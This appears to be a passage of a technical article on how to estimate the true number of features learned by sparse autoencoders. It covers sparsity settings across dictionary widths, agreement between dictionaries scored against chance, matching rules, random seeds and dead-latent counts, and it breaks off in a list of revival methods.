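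They also tested this on five features with a true L0 of 2, starting an SAE at the correct directions but with an L0 of 1.8. Training moved the SAE away from those directions. When one feature was positively correlated with the others, the latents for the other features gained a positive component of that feature. When the correlation was negative, they gained a negative component. Without correlation, the latents did not mix features.

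The correlations are in the data, so separately trained SAEs could learn similar mixtures and agree on them. *Position* likewise warns that high agreement together with poor reconstruction may mean L0 is too low.

*Position* also tests sparsity, using 40 planted features, a dictionary of 40 latents and exactly 8 active features per input. Recovery was best when $k$, the number of latents the TopK SAE keeps per input, was also 8. It fell sharply for smaller $k$ and gradually for larger $k$. The paper therefore recommends erring high by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.5 when the true sparsity is uncertain. The test is unusual because the data have only 8 dimensions and almost any 8 directions can reconstruct every input. Still, its results agree with *Sparse but Wrong* that recovery is best when $k$ matches the true sparsity and that setting $k$ too high is safer than setting it too low.

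An L0 that is too low is also harder to correct later than one that is too high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started one SAE with an L0 of 20 and another with an L0 of 2, then gradually moved both to the correct value of 11. The first learned the true features, while the second kept many incorrect latents.

### What happens when L0 is the same at every width

The correct L0 is lower for a narrow dictionary. With 25 latents for the 50 features, an SAE can at best learn the 25 most common features, of which 7.6 are active on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the cleanest latents near that value, although even these contained traces of features that the dictionary was too narrow to represent.

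The same reasoning applies to Conjecture's test data, which has 512 features and a true L0 of 5. The table leaves out the random variation in firing rates and is based on the assumption that a narrow dictionary learns the most common features.

| Width | Share of feature activity covered | Correct L0 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 48% | 2.4 |
| 128 | 73% | 3.6 |
| 256 | 93% | 4.6 |
| 512 | 100% | 5.0 |
| 1024 | 100% | 5.0 |

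If L0 is fixed at 5 across the sweep, it is correct for dictionaries with 512 or more latents and too high for narrower ones. The narrow dictionaries would then probably agree less with the wider ones, which would help produce a peak at 512. If L0 is fixed at 2.4, it is correct for the 64-latent dictionary but about half the correct value for the wide ones. The wide dictionaries' latents would mix features, agreement could fall as width increases, and the peak might appear far below $G$, at the width where the chosen L0 happened to be correct.

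On this data, the correct L0 hardly changes between 256 and 512 latents, so using the same L0 at every width causes little error near the true count. If rare features account for a larger share of activity in a language model, the correct L0 could keep rising over a much larger range of widths.

One alternative is to fix the penalty and let L0 adjust. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried this with JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent has its own learned threshold for firing. L0 stayed close to the true value of 11 over a wide range of penalty coefficients. They showed this on planted features at a single width, so it is uncertain whether one coefficient would give the correct L0 at every width of a sweep.

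Another approach is to tune L0 separately at each width, using a measure that needs only one dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents within a dictionary. When latents mix features, this average rises, because latents that share a feature have more similar directions. In tests with planted features, the average was lowest at the correct L0, including for the 25-latent dictionary.

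On two small language models, with dictionaries of 32,768 latents, the average rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200. Performance on tests that predict known labels from a few latents also peaked near that L0. Most public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100. But for one layer the average barely changed over a long range of higher L0 values, and they recommend the measure mainly for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low.

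### Loss stickiness, an abandoned signal

In 2022, Conjecture hoped to find both the penalty and the width from the training loss. When it raised the penalty at a fixed width of 512, the reconstruction loss stayed nearly constant over a range of penalties and then jumped. The sparsity part of the loss also had a flat stretch, then fell to zero when no latent fired. Recovery of the true features was high where the two flat stretches overlapped. Conjecture called this loss stickiness. A dictionary that is too narrow should have no flat stretch, because it has no spare latents and any extra sparsity worsens reconstruction.

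To search over width as well, Conjecture took the logarithm of each of the two parts of the loss, standardized each over the whole grid by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and added them. The right width was hard to identify from this combined loss, even on the test data. On a language model, the combined loss dropped sharply at around 1,000 latents and had a flat region at around 32,000, with no clear peak at either.

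Sharkey and colleagues marked the signal as deprecated in their early-2023 update. They thought it combined the losses poorly and found that full and partial recovery were harder to tell apart than with the other signals, though they had no theoretical objection to it. Another drawback is that standardizing over the grid makes an SAE's score change when the researcher adds other SAEs to the sweep. The results in *Sparse but Wrong* suggest a more basic objection to relying on the loss, because an SAE with too low an L0 can reconstruct its inputs better with wrong directions than with the true ones.

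### Undertrained dictionaries

Conjecture's first SAEs on a language model agreed poorly with one another. Conjecture suggested, as one explanation, that the directions had not converged even though the losses nearly had. Sharkey later strongly suspected undertraining. In the early-2023 update, the plots for a language model looked much more like those for planted features, and the team blamed severe undertraining for the earlier difference. But the new model was also far smaller, with a 16-dimensional residual stream instead of a 256-dimensional one, so training may not account for all of the improvement.

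In the June 2023 replication on a small transformer, mean agreement rose with more training, but so slowly that the group couldn't tell whether it would ever converge fully. The number of latents with an MCS above 0.9 grew considerably even while the mean barely changed, so the matched count is the more sensitive check. In *Position*, agreement between SAEs trained separately on Pythia-160M was still rising for some designs after 250,000 training steps.

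Wider dictionaries need more data, as the bound from Sulam and colleagues suggests. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, measured how many different activation vectors an SAE needs before adding more stops improving reconstruction. An SAE with about 16,000 latents needed 20 to 40 million, and one with about 128,000 needed 160 to 320 million, which is roughly 1,200 to 2,400 per latent in both cases. Conjecture had stored about 15 million vectors for dictionaries of up to 102,400 latents, or about 150 per latent at the largest width. The comparison is rough, because the language models differ and good reconstruction doesn't guarantee correct directions. Koriagin and colleagues also held L0 at 32 for every width.

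Training dictionaries of every width for the same length puts the widest ones at a disadvantage. When Koriagin and colleagues doubled the total training from 640 million to 1.28 billion vectors, counting repeats, the share of variance explained rose by less than 0.001 for the narrowest dictionary and by about 0.009 for the widest.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives a less demanding rule for total training. The number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as the width to the power 0.6 on GPT-2 small and 0.65 on GPT-4, so doubling the width requires about one and a half times as many tokens. The paper notes that this can't continue indefinitely, because the training signal for each latent would shrink towards zero. The largest learning rate that converged was inversely proportional to the square root of the width, so a rate that works for a narrow dictionary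 may be too high for a wide one.

Public SAEs don't solve this problem. According to *The Geometric Wall* (2026), the Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on 4 billion tokens at widths up to 16,000 latents, 8 billion at widths from 32,000 to 524,000, and 16 billion at a million. Under the 0.65 rule, a dictionary with a million latents would need about 60 billion tokens to converge as well as the 16,000-latent ones. An agreement curve from these dictionaries would therefore mix the effects of width and training length.

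*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that some latents remain specific to one run even when SAEs train for longer. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the effect of training depends on sparsity. After a billion tokens, about 64% of latents reappeared across runs at $k = 64$ and 56% at $k = 128$. At $k = 256$, the share stayed near zero throughout training. Choosing a high $k$ to avoid mixtures can therefore leave too little agreement between runs to estimate the number of true features.

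### Choices to fix and report

A sweep over width needs four decisions in advance.

- Sparsity: use a penalty that isn't divided by the width, or tune $k$ separately at each width, starting from the high side. Report the L0 that each SAE reached as well as the setting. Choosing $k$ by maximizing agreement is risky because dictionaries can agree on mixtures.
- Data per latent: increase the number of distinct activation vectors in proportion to width. Report the total training too, along with the average number of times each latent fired, which is the number of training vectors times L0 divided by $m$. With 1.28 billion vectors and an L0 of 32, that is about 2.5 million firings per latent at width 16,384 but only about 310,000 at width 131,072.
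- Seeds: train several SAEs from different random weights at each width. If two dictionaries of the same width disagree, their disagreement with a wider one says little about whether they are too narrow.
- Convergence: compute the whole agreement curve partway through training and again at the end, using the matched count as well as the mean. If the peak moves to a larger width with more training, the estimate still depends on the training budget.

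A sweep over six widths, five sparsity settings and three seeds requires 90 SAEs. If the width doubles at each step and the amount of training data grows in proportion, each SAE takes four times as much compute as one at the previous width, and the full sweep takes about 20 times as much as training the widest SAE once.

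## Scoring agreement against chance

A mean agreement of 0.5 could mean that half the latents have near-exact counterparts in the wider dictionary, or that all of them have loose ones. If the activation space has few dimensions, the two dictionaries' latents might even be unrelated, because random directions can also score 0.5. A researcher needs both the chance level and the individual scores to tell these cases apart.

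### What unrelated directions score

Start with two random directions in $d$ dimensions. Rotating both together doesn't change their cosine, so let the first point along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate, $z$, of a random point on the unit sphere. The slice of the sphere at height $z$ has radius $\sqrt{1-z^2}$, so it shrinks as $z$ approaches 1 or −1. This gives the density

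$$f(z) = \frac{\Gamma(d/2)}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\Gamma((d-1)/2)}\,(1-z^2)^{(d-3)/2}$$

The fraction in front only makes the total probability equal 1. The variable $z$ has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.09 in 128 dimensions.

A latent's MCS is the largest of $M$ such cosines, where $M$ is the width of the other dictionary. The largest is below $x$ only if all $M$ are. If $F_d(x)$ is the probability that one random cosine is at most $x$, then

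$$P(\text{MCS} \le x) = F_d(x)^M$$

With 128 dimensions and 8,192 latents in the wider dictionary, the average MCS of a random direction is about 0.33, and 95% of random directions score between 0.29 and 0.39.

A common shortcut is $\sqrt{2 \ln M / d}$. It is derived by approximating the chance that one cosine exceeds $x$ as $e^{-dx^2/2}$, then solving for the $x$ that one direction in $M$ should exceed. This approximation overestimates how common large cosines are, so the shortcut gives too high a value. The table compares it with the exact formula for $M = 8192$.

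| Dimensions | Standard deviation of one cosine | Chance level of the MCS | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 1.06 |
| 32 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 128 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 768 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 4,096 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

In 16 dimensions, the shortcut gives an impossible cosine, and unrelated directions would pass a matching threshold of 0.7. Dictionary width affects the chance level much less than dimension does. In 128 dimensions, increasing the width from 512 to 8,192 latents raises the chance level only from 0.27 to 0.33.

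Published versions of the shortcut are worth checking, because at least one omits the factor of 2. In *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark with planted features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) derive the exact distribution of the largest absolute cosine, which gives about 0.15 for their 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. They then give the approximation $\sqrt{\ln N / D}$, where $N$ is the number of features and $D$ the dimension. Without the factor of 2, this gives only 0.11.

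A significance threshold for single pairs is also too low for an MCS. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a study of text-search models, sets the threshold at three standard deviations, or about 0.108 in 768 dimensions. Over 99.7% of random pairs have a cosine within that distance of zero. But an MCS is the highest cosine among thousands of pairs, and nearly every random direction has a cosine above 0.108 with at least one of 8,192 others.

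### Two peaks in a small transformer

In June 2023, the group that had replicated Conjecture's toy experiments looked at the individual scores on a language model. It trained a six-layer transformer with a 32-dimensional residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and adds to. Six SAEs, with widths doubling from 256 to 8,192, used activations from 128 neurons in one layer, so the relevant dimension is 128 rather than 32. The SAEs had the same sparsity penalty but different random starting weights.

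When the group compared the 1,024-latent dictionary with the 8,192-latent one, the scores had two peaks, one near 0.3 and the other near 1. The formula gives a score of about 0.33 for unrelated directions, close to the lower peak.

A follow-up analysis of the same SAEs tested this match directly by comparing the learned scores below 0.5 with scores from random dictionaries of the same sizes. The histograms were almost identical. The analysis measured the difference with the earth mover's distance, the least amount of shifting needed to turn one histogram into another. The learned scores were at most about twice as far from the random ones as two random sets were from each other. Doubling the width of the wider random dictionary changed the histogram far more than replacing random directions with learned ones did. The match was similar for dictionaries of 1,024 to 4,096 latents and weaker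 for 512.

Latents that scored near 1 against one wider dictionary usually scored near 1 against another, and the same latents tended to score low each time, so the high scores were not luck in a single comparison.

The share of latents in the high-scoring peak fell from over 90% in the 256-latent dictionary to under 25% in the 4,096-latent one. The number of high-scoring latents still rose throughout this range, though more slowly than the number of low-scoring ones. Because their number had not levelled off, the experiment doesn't give an estimate of $G$. But it shows that many more directions recur than the layer has neurons, since even the narrowest dictionary had over 230 high-scoring latents.

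The follow-up analysis could not determine what the low-scoring latents were. They might be dead, fit noise, or represent real features that the wider SAE missed. In the last case, the matched count would be too low.

### Why the mean falls while the count rises

The idealized agreement curve extends easily to imperfect matches. If a share $p$ of the latents match with average similarity $h$, and the rest score the chance level $c$, the mean is

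$$A = p\,h + (1-p)\,c$$

and the matched count is $p\,m$. As an illustration, treat the limits from the small transformer as exact values, and set $h = 1$ and $c = 0.33$.

| Width | Matched share | Mean | Matched latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 90% | 0.93 | 230 |
| 4,096 | 25% | 0.50 | 1,024 |

The mean depends on the matched share, which falls by a factor of 3.6. The number of recurring directions also depends on the width, which grows sixteenfold, so that number more than quadruples. A researcher looking for the highest mean would therefore choose the 256-latent dictionary, even though it contains far fewer recurring directions than the wider one.

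Inverting the idealized agreement curve corrects the mean for chance, but it assumes that every matched latent scores exactly 1. If 1,000 of 4,096 latents match with an average similarity of 0.9, the mean is 0.47 and the corrected estimate is about 850. Counting the latents that score above 0.7 gives 1,000, as long as all the matches exceed that threshold. The count also doesn't need a separate value of $c$ for every pair of widths. If the scores have two well-separated peaks, any threshold in the gap gives nearly the same count.

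### When random directions are too weak a baseline

The chance formula assumes that unrelated latents spread evenly over all $d$ dimensions. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, and latents trained on them may cluster in the same region even when they represent different features. If unrelated latents occupied only 60% of the 128 dimensions in the small transformer, the chance level would rise from 0.33 to about 0.42.

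On a larger model, the poorly matched latents don't look random. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained two 32,768-latent SAEs on the 768-dimensional output of one layer of Pythia-160M, then paired their latents once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. Where the two pairings disagreed, the average similarity was 0.33, about twice the chance level of 0.15. Random directions would reach 0.33 only if they were confined to about 150 of the 768 dimensions. Some of these latents may instead represent related but different features. Either way, a score above chance does not establish that two latents represent the same feature.

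The raw score can also rank two models in the wrong order. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the subspaces spanned by a cluster of latents in SAEs trained from different seeds, using the average squared cosine of the angles between subspaces as the score. GPT-2 scores 0.683 and Pythia-6.9B scores 0.274. But the GPT-2 cluster spans 455 of 768 dimensions, and random subspaces of that size would score 0.592, compared with 0.029 for Pythia-6.9B. Rescaling so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1 gives 0.22 for GPT-2 and 0.25 for Pythia-6.9B.

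Small synthetic tests can have the same problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the position paper discussed earlier, reports a test with 16 features planted in 8 dimensions. After one-to-one matching, TopK SAEs scored 0.97 and standard ReLU SAEs scored 0.63. In 8 dimensions, a random direction's best match among 16 others averages about 0.68 if either sign counts, as it did in this test. One-to-one matching lowers the chance level somewhat, but the standard SAEs may still have done little better than random directions.

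The easiest safeguard is to score random dictionaries the same way as the learned ones. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve differential equations, compares its scores with the agreement between two random dictionaries of the same size. This baseline accounts for the matching rule but not for crowding.

As a stricter baseline, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trains SAEs on a randomly initialized GPT-2, which has learned nothing. Over a wide range of thresholds, the share of latents that recurred across seeds fell sharply for this network but stayed large for the trained GPT-2. Automatically generated explanations of the latents could score well on both networks, so those scores would not have revealed the difference.

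### Matching rules and duplicates

One-to-one matching stops several latents from being matched to the same nearest neighbour. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. It is much slower than a nearest-neighbour search. Song and colleagues needed a few hours on a multi-core processor to match dictionaries of 65,536 latents.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, set a similarity threshold first and then use two other rules:

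- Maximum matching finds the largest possible number of one-to-one pairs above the threshold.
- Exclusive matching counts a pair only if neither latent has any other partner above the threshold.

The next table shows how each rule handles duplicates. Different letters stand for perpendicular directions, and a repeated letter is a second copy. In each case, the dictionaries share two distinct directions, $a$ and $b$.

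| Narrower dictionary | Wider dictionary | Nearest neighbour | Maximum | Exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a, b, x$ | $a, b, y, z$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $a, a, b$ | $a, b, y, z$ | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| $a, a, b$ | $a, a, b, y$ | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Nearest-neighbour matching counts every copy in the narrower dictionary. Maximum matching removes the extra copy only if the wider dictionary has no extra copy. Exclusive matching drops the duplicated feature altogether. Only merging the copies before matching gives 2 in every case. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* removes near-duplicates this way when it pools latents from several SAEs, treating two latents as copies if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7.

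Shared nearest neighbours occur in practice. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents, searching the narrower dictionary for a close match to each latent in the wider one. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 have no close match. The other 879 have close matches among 768 latents, so at least 111 of them must share a partner with another latent. Latents that share a partner may be copies or more specific versions of the same latent. Averaging over the narrower dictionary, as the MMCS does, avoids this source of double counting.

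The choice of rule also made little difference in other comparisons between dictionaries of equal width. When *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* replaced nearest-neighbour matching with one-to-one matching, 97.8% of the latents matched under either rule were matched under both. Peng and colleagues compared SAEs trained on different datasets and found that 26% to 59% of latents matched under the maximum rule and 25% to 57% under the exclusive rule. When the widths differ, counting matches under both rules is a quick way to check for duplicates, because a large gap between the counts means that many latents have more than one possible partner.

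### Choosing a threshold

The usual cosine similarity thresholds are 0.7 and 0.9. In 128 or more dimensions, random directions almost never reach either. With 8,192 latents in 128 dimensions, fewer than one random direction in 100,000 has a cosine of even 0.5 with any latent. The choice of threshold therefore depends on how different two directions can be and still count as the same feature. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees, and 0.9 allows about 26.

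The lower threshold accepts both mixtures from the earlier examples, whose best cosines with a true feature were 0.71 and 0.83. This is a serious weakness for estimating $G$, because a dictionary that is too narrow and has learned only mixtures could appear fully matched. A threshold of 0.9 rejects both mixtures, but it also rejects latents that are close to the right direction and have not finished training.

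Reporting the count at several thresholds shows how much the estimate depends on the threshold. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, raising the threshold reduced the share of latents that recur in nearly every run for every type of SAE tested, but the ranking of the types stayed broadly the same. Changing the threshold may therefore change the estimated number of features without changing which SAE appears more consistent. Under the exclusive rule, a lower threshold can reduce the count, because it gives latents competing partners.

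### Comparing directions or activations

Two latents with similar directions might still fire on different inputs. Instead of comparing directions, one can run both SAEs on the same data and correlate the latents' activations. This takes more compute, and the result depends on the data.

Direction similarity and activation similarity agree well for close matches. For the two GPT-2 dictionaries, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* reports that above a cosine of 0.5, direction similarity explains 87% of the variance in activation similarity. Peng and colleagues found a larger difference between the measures when they required a match in every wider dictionary. For one text-embedding model, 73% of the latents in a 4,096-latent dictionary had such a match by direction, and 60% did by activation.

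Latents with more similar directions also tend to seem more similar in meaning. Song and colleagues generated explanations for paired latents and had a language model rate their similarity from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine below about 0.11 averaged 1.7, and those above 0.58 averaged 8.3, though each average came from only 20 pairs. Comparing directions is good enough for a first count, and activation correlations are most useful for checking latents near the threshold.

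### Comparing two seeds at the same width

A latent can lack a match in a wider dictionary because the width changed or because the random seed changed. Comparing two SAEs of the same width trained with different seeds measures the effect of the seed alone.

Paulo and Belrose found that only 42% of latents were shared between their two Pythia-160M SAEs, although both were trained on the same data in the same order. They counted a latent as shared only if matching by encoder and by decoder gave the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 on both. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, the share was 30%. When they expanded the Pythia-160M set to nine SAEs, about 35% of an average SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight, compared with 58% when there was only one other. One extra SAE therefore lacks many latents that would appear in further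 runs.

Song and colleagues report better agreement. Their score is the mean absolute cosine after one-to-one matching between two SAEs of equal width. For TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, it is about 0.80, and about 83% of pairs have a cosine above 0.58. Because 0.80 is a mean similarity and 42% is the share of latents that pass a strict rule, the two results conflict less than they seem to. Their SAEs were also half as wide as those behind the 42% figure, were trained on a different part of the network, and used the training settings that gave the highest agreement.

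The SAEs being compared must start from different random weights. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that the apparent stability of the archetypal SAE design came from shared starting weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Gemma Scope team that all Gemma Scope SAEs had started from the same random seed, so agreement among them may overstate how much the data determine the learned features.

Agreement between seeds also changes when the dictionary is too wide. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data with 80 planted features. The SAEs scored 0.95 on recovering the features but only 0.77 on agreement with each other. Each SAE had 80 surplus latents, which could differ between runs.

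Peng and colleagues measured agreement both between seeds and with wider dictionaries. On an embedding model, 92% of the latents in a 512-latent SAE had a match under another seed, while 59% had one in every wider SAE. At 32,768 latents the figures were 54.5% and 48.5%, so the seed could account for most of the missing matches at that width. The comparison at 512 latents is uneven because the 59% figure counts only latents with a match in all eight wider SAEs, while the 92% figure requires just one match. If a latent reappears in 92% of runs and its misses are independent, it has only about a 51% chance of appearing in all eight. A fairer control would compare the dictionary with one wider SAE at a time, or with eight SAEs of its own width.

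Repeated seeds show that misses are far from independent. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but this average hides two groups. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. A researcher can therefore count the latents that reappear in at least 95% of runs and see whether that number levels off with width. Multiplying the paper's shares by the widths gives these counts:

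| Model and layer | Width 16,384 | Width 32,768 | Width 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 7,300 | 14,400 | 28,300 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 8,400 | 18,600 | 20,700 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 10 | 7,600 | 17,300 | 29,900 |

For GPT-2, the count nearly doubles with each doubling of the width, so the true count, if there is one, must lie beyond this range. In layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the count almost levels off at about 20,000, while the share of latents that reappear in almost no other run rises from 10% to 47%, as expected when a dictionary has many surplus latents. Undertraining could produce the same pattern, because the SAEs trained on a billion tokens regardless of width.

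## Counting dead latents as a second signal

Measuring agreement requires at least two dictionaries, and the widest one in a series never gets a score. Conjecture also proposed counting dead latents, which can be done for each dictionary on its own. If an SAE already has a latent for every true feature, any further latent has nothing to represent, and the sparsity penalty should keep it from activating. Dead latents should therefore start to appear just after the width passes $G$.

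### Why surplus latents should die

The loss used earlier to explain the penalty also shows what happens to a surplus latent. Write $\beta$ for $\alpha d/m$, the price of one unit of activation. One feature $f$ is active, and a latent pointing along $f$ fires slightly too weakly, which leaves an error of $(\beta/2)f$. Now let a surplus latent, whose direction has cosine similarity $\rho$ with $f$, fire with a small strength $\varepsilon$. The loss changes by

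$$\beta\,(1-\rho)\,\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2$$

This is positive, so training pushes the surplus latent back towards zero. The push is strongest for a latent perpendicular to $f$ and almost disappears for a close copy. An exact copy can survive because the L1 penalty depends only on the two copies' total activation, not on how it is split between them.

A surplus latent can also stay active by representing a pair of features. If two perpendicular features are active together, the error is $(\beta/2)(f_1+f_2)$. For a latent midway between them, the first term of the change becomes $\beta(1-\sqrt{2})\varepsilon$, which is negative. Firing this one latent instead of the other two cuts the total activation by about 30%. The more often features occur together, the more surplus latents can stay active this way.

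A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, and a latent dies if it never ranks among the $k$ largest. If $k$ is higher than the true L0, the SAE has places left over on every input after representing the true features, and surplus latents can stay alive by filling them.

If all the surplus latents die and no others do, there are $\max(m-G, 0)$ dead latents and $\min(m, G)$ live ones. The live count then levels off at $G$, like the matched count.

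### The 2022 result

On its test data with 512 true features, Conjecture found almost no dead latents in dictionaries with 512 latents or fewer. Latents died when the dictionary was too wide or the penalty too strong. The largest dictionary with the largest penalty and no dead latents had 512 latents and a coefficient of 0.177. That coefficient is within the range of 0.03 to 0.3 where the SAE recovered the true features best, so counting dead latents identified a good dictionary size and penalty without using the list of true features.

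The selected width matched the true count exactly, partly because the grid included that count. With 700 true features and doubling widths, the same rule would have returned 512, while the live and matched counts would ideally both stop at 700.

The rule also needs a sensible range of penalties, because a strong enough penalty kills latents at any width. The loss divided the penalty by the width, so the same coefficient penalized wide dictionaries less than narrow ones and made their latents less likely to die. A coefficient of 0.177 at 4,096 latents had the same effect as 0.022 at 512. The first language-model test, which found no dead latents at any width, used the same divided penalty.

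### How long a latent must stay silent

For the test data, Conjecture used a window of the last 500 minibatches of 256 inputs, or 128,000 inputs. Even the rarest true feature fires on about one input in 3,400, so a latent that tracks it would fire nearly 40 times in that window and would not be wrongly counted as dead.

For the language model, the window was 3,000 minibatches, or 768,000 inputs. If a feature fires independently on a fraction $p$ of inputs, the chance that it does not fire in $W$ inputs is about $e^{-pW}$. A feature that fires once in ten million inputs has a 93% chance of not firing in the whole window, and a latent that represents it perfectly would then count as dead. The table applies the formula to windows that researchers have used.

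| Window (inputs) | Rarest feature with a 95% chance of firing | Chance that a one-in-ten-million feature looks dead |
|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 1 in 43,000 | 99% |
| 500,000 | 1 in 167,000 | 95% |
| 768,000 | 1 in 256,000 | 93% |
| 1 million | 1 in 334,000 | 90% |
| 5 million | 1 in 1.7 million | 61% |
| 10 million | 1 in 3.3 million | 37% |

Even the longest of these would often misclassify such a feature. Reducing the error to 5% would take about 30 million inputs.

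Inputs are rarely independent, which makes the effective window shorter. MacMillan and Ouellette trained SAEs on GraphCast, a weather-forecasting network, with a window of five million activation vectors (*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, 2025). GraphCast produces 40,962 vectors for each six-hourly snapshot of the atmosphere, so the window covers about 122 snapshots. If the snapshots were fed in date order, the window would span about a month, and a latent that fires only in the northern winter would look dead every summer. Text has the same problem on a smaller scale, because a rare topic tends to fill one document and then not appear again for a long time.

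A researcher can avoid most of this by counting after training, with the weights frozen, on a large shuffled sample. A count made during training also misses latents that stopped firing less than one window ago.

### Latents that are dead before training starts

Some latents are dead from the first step, for reasons unrelated to $G$. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained SAEs with the same settings on different networks. Almost no latents were dead on the language model GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure.

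The cause is the average activation vector, $\mu$. Before the ReLU, latent $i$ computes

$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

where $w_i$ holds its encoder weights. The first term is the same for every input. If it is strongly negative, no input can bring the sum above zero and the latent never fires. Simon and colleagues measure the size of the problem by $\gamma$, the length of $\mu$ divided by the typical size of the variation around it. For random starting weights and $N$ inputs, the share of latents that never fire is approximately

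$$\Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad C = \Phi^{-1}\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With 100,000 inputs, $C$ is about 4.26. TopK adds a second way to die, because a few latents that point along $\mu$ have the largest values on every input and crowd out the rest. The next table evaluates the formulas for both, with 8,192 latents and $k = 64$.

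| $\gamma$ | Never above zero | Never among the 64 largest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| Very large | 50% | 99% |

Across 454 combinations of network and layer, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation with the measured death rates of 0.82 for the first cause and 0.89 for the second. The formula somewhat overestimates deaths when a few inputs have unusually large activations, since those inputs can switch on a latent that the formula counts as dead.

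Conjecture's test data don't have this problem. Their $\gamma$ is only about 0.14, ignoring random variation in firing rates, so the formula predicts that no latents will die at the start. The toy result therefore can't show how the signal behaves on activations with a large average.

Training revives dead latents slowly. In synthetic tests by Simon and colleagues with $\gamma$ at 20, the latents that TopK had crowded out revived within about 200,000 steps. Those stuck below zero revived only as the bias, a learned vector that the SAE subtracts from every input, approached $\mu$. At a $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead after two million steps. Starting the bias at the centre of the activations solves the problem with no extra compute.

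On one layer of ESM3, another protein model, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of ordinary training, but almost none were when the bias started at the centre. In a dictionary of 8,192 latents, counting the live ones would give an estimate of about 2,000 features in the first case and more than 8,000 in the second, even though the layer is the same.

Simon and colleagues checked the ESM3 SAEs against 187 known biological concepts. An uncentred dictionary with 8,192 latents captured 73 of them, and a centred one with 2,048 captured 100. Most of the larger dictionary's latents were dead even though many concepts still had no latent, so the dead latents were not surplus.

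Centring doesn't always prevent dead latents. In Evo1, a model of DNA, four directions out of 4,096 carry 99% of the variance, and 58% of latents were dead after training even with a centred start. Rescaling the activations so that every direction varied equally left no latents dead at the start. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried.

### Sparsity, learning rate and training objective

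On language models, the training settings have a large effect. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs with 46,080 latents on GPT-2 small. They used no revival method and counted a latent as alive if it fired at least once in 500,000 tokens. For ordinary SAEs with an L1 penalty, they report these live counts:

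| Layer | Penalty coefficient | L0 | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 73.5 | 41,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 18.4 | 18,000 |
| 6 | 4 | 69.4 | 26,000 |
| 6 | 6 | 42.8 | 21,000 |
| 10 | 6 | 162.7 | 33,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 74.9 | 28,000 |

In layer 2, a fivefold increase in the penalty removed more than half of the live latents. All six dictionaries have dead latents, which would imply that 46,080 exceeds $G$ in every layer if the presence of dead latents were the only criterion. The live counts do not give a stable estimate of $G$.

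Higher learning rates also left fewer live latents at the same level of performance. The training objective affected the count too. Braun and colleagues trained other SAEs to preserve the language model's output instead of its activations, and these had between 15,000 and 25,000 live latents in the runs they compared. They argue that ordinary SAEs use latents to represent patterns in the activations that hardly affect the output. If so, part of the difference in counts comes from what each objective rewards and would remain even with perfect training.

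An L1 penalty can also kill latents that would have been useful. In early 2024, Anthropic researchers wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread that the penalty was "killing off features before they find a useful direction", and called this a constant struggle. This can happen at any width, including widths far below $G$.

### Revival methods

Most researchers who train SAEs want to get rid of dead latents, which waste computation, and they have developed several ways to revive them. Simon and colleagues describe three.

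- Resampling periodically gives dead latents new weights, pointed towards inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly.
- Ghost gradients send dead latents a training signal from a reconstruction that uses only them.
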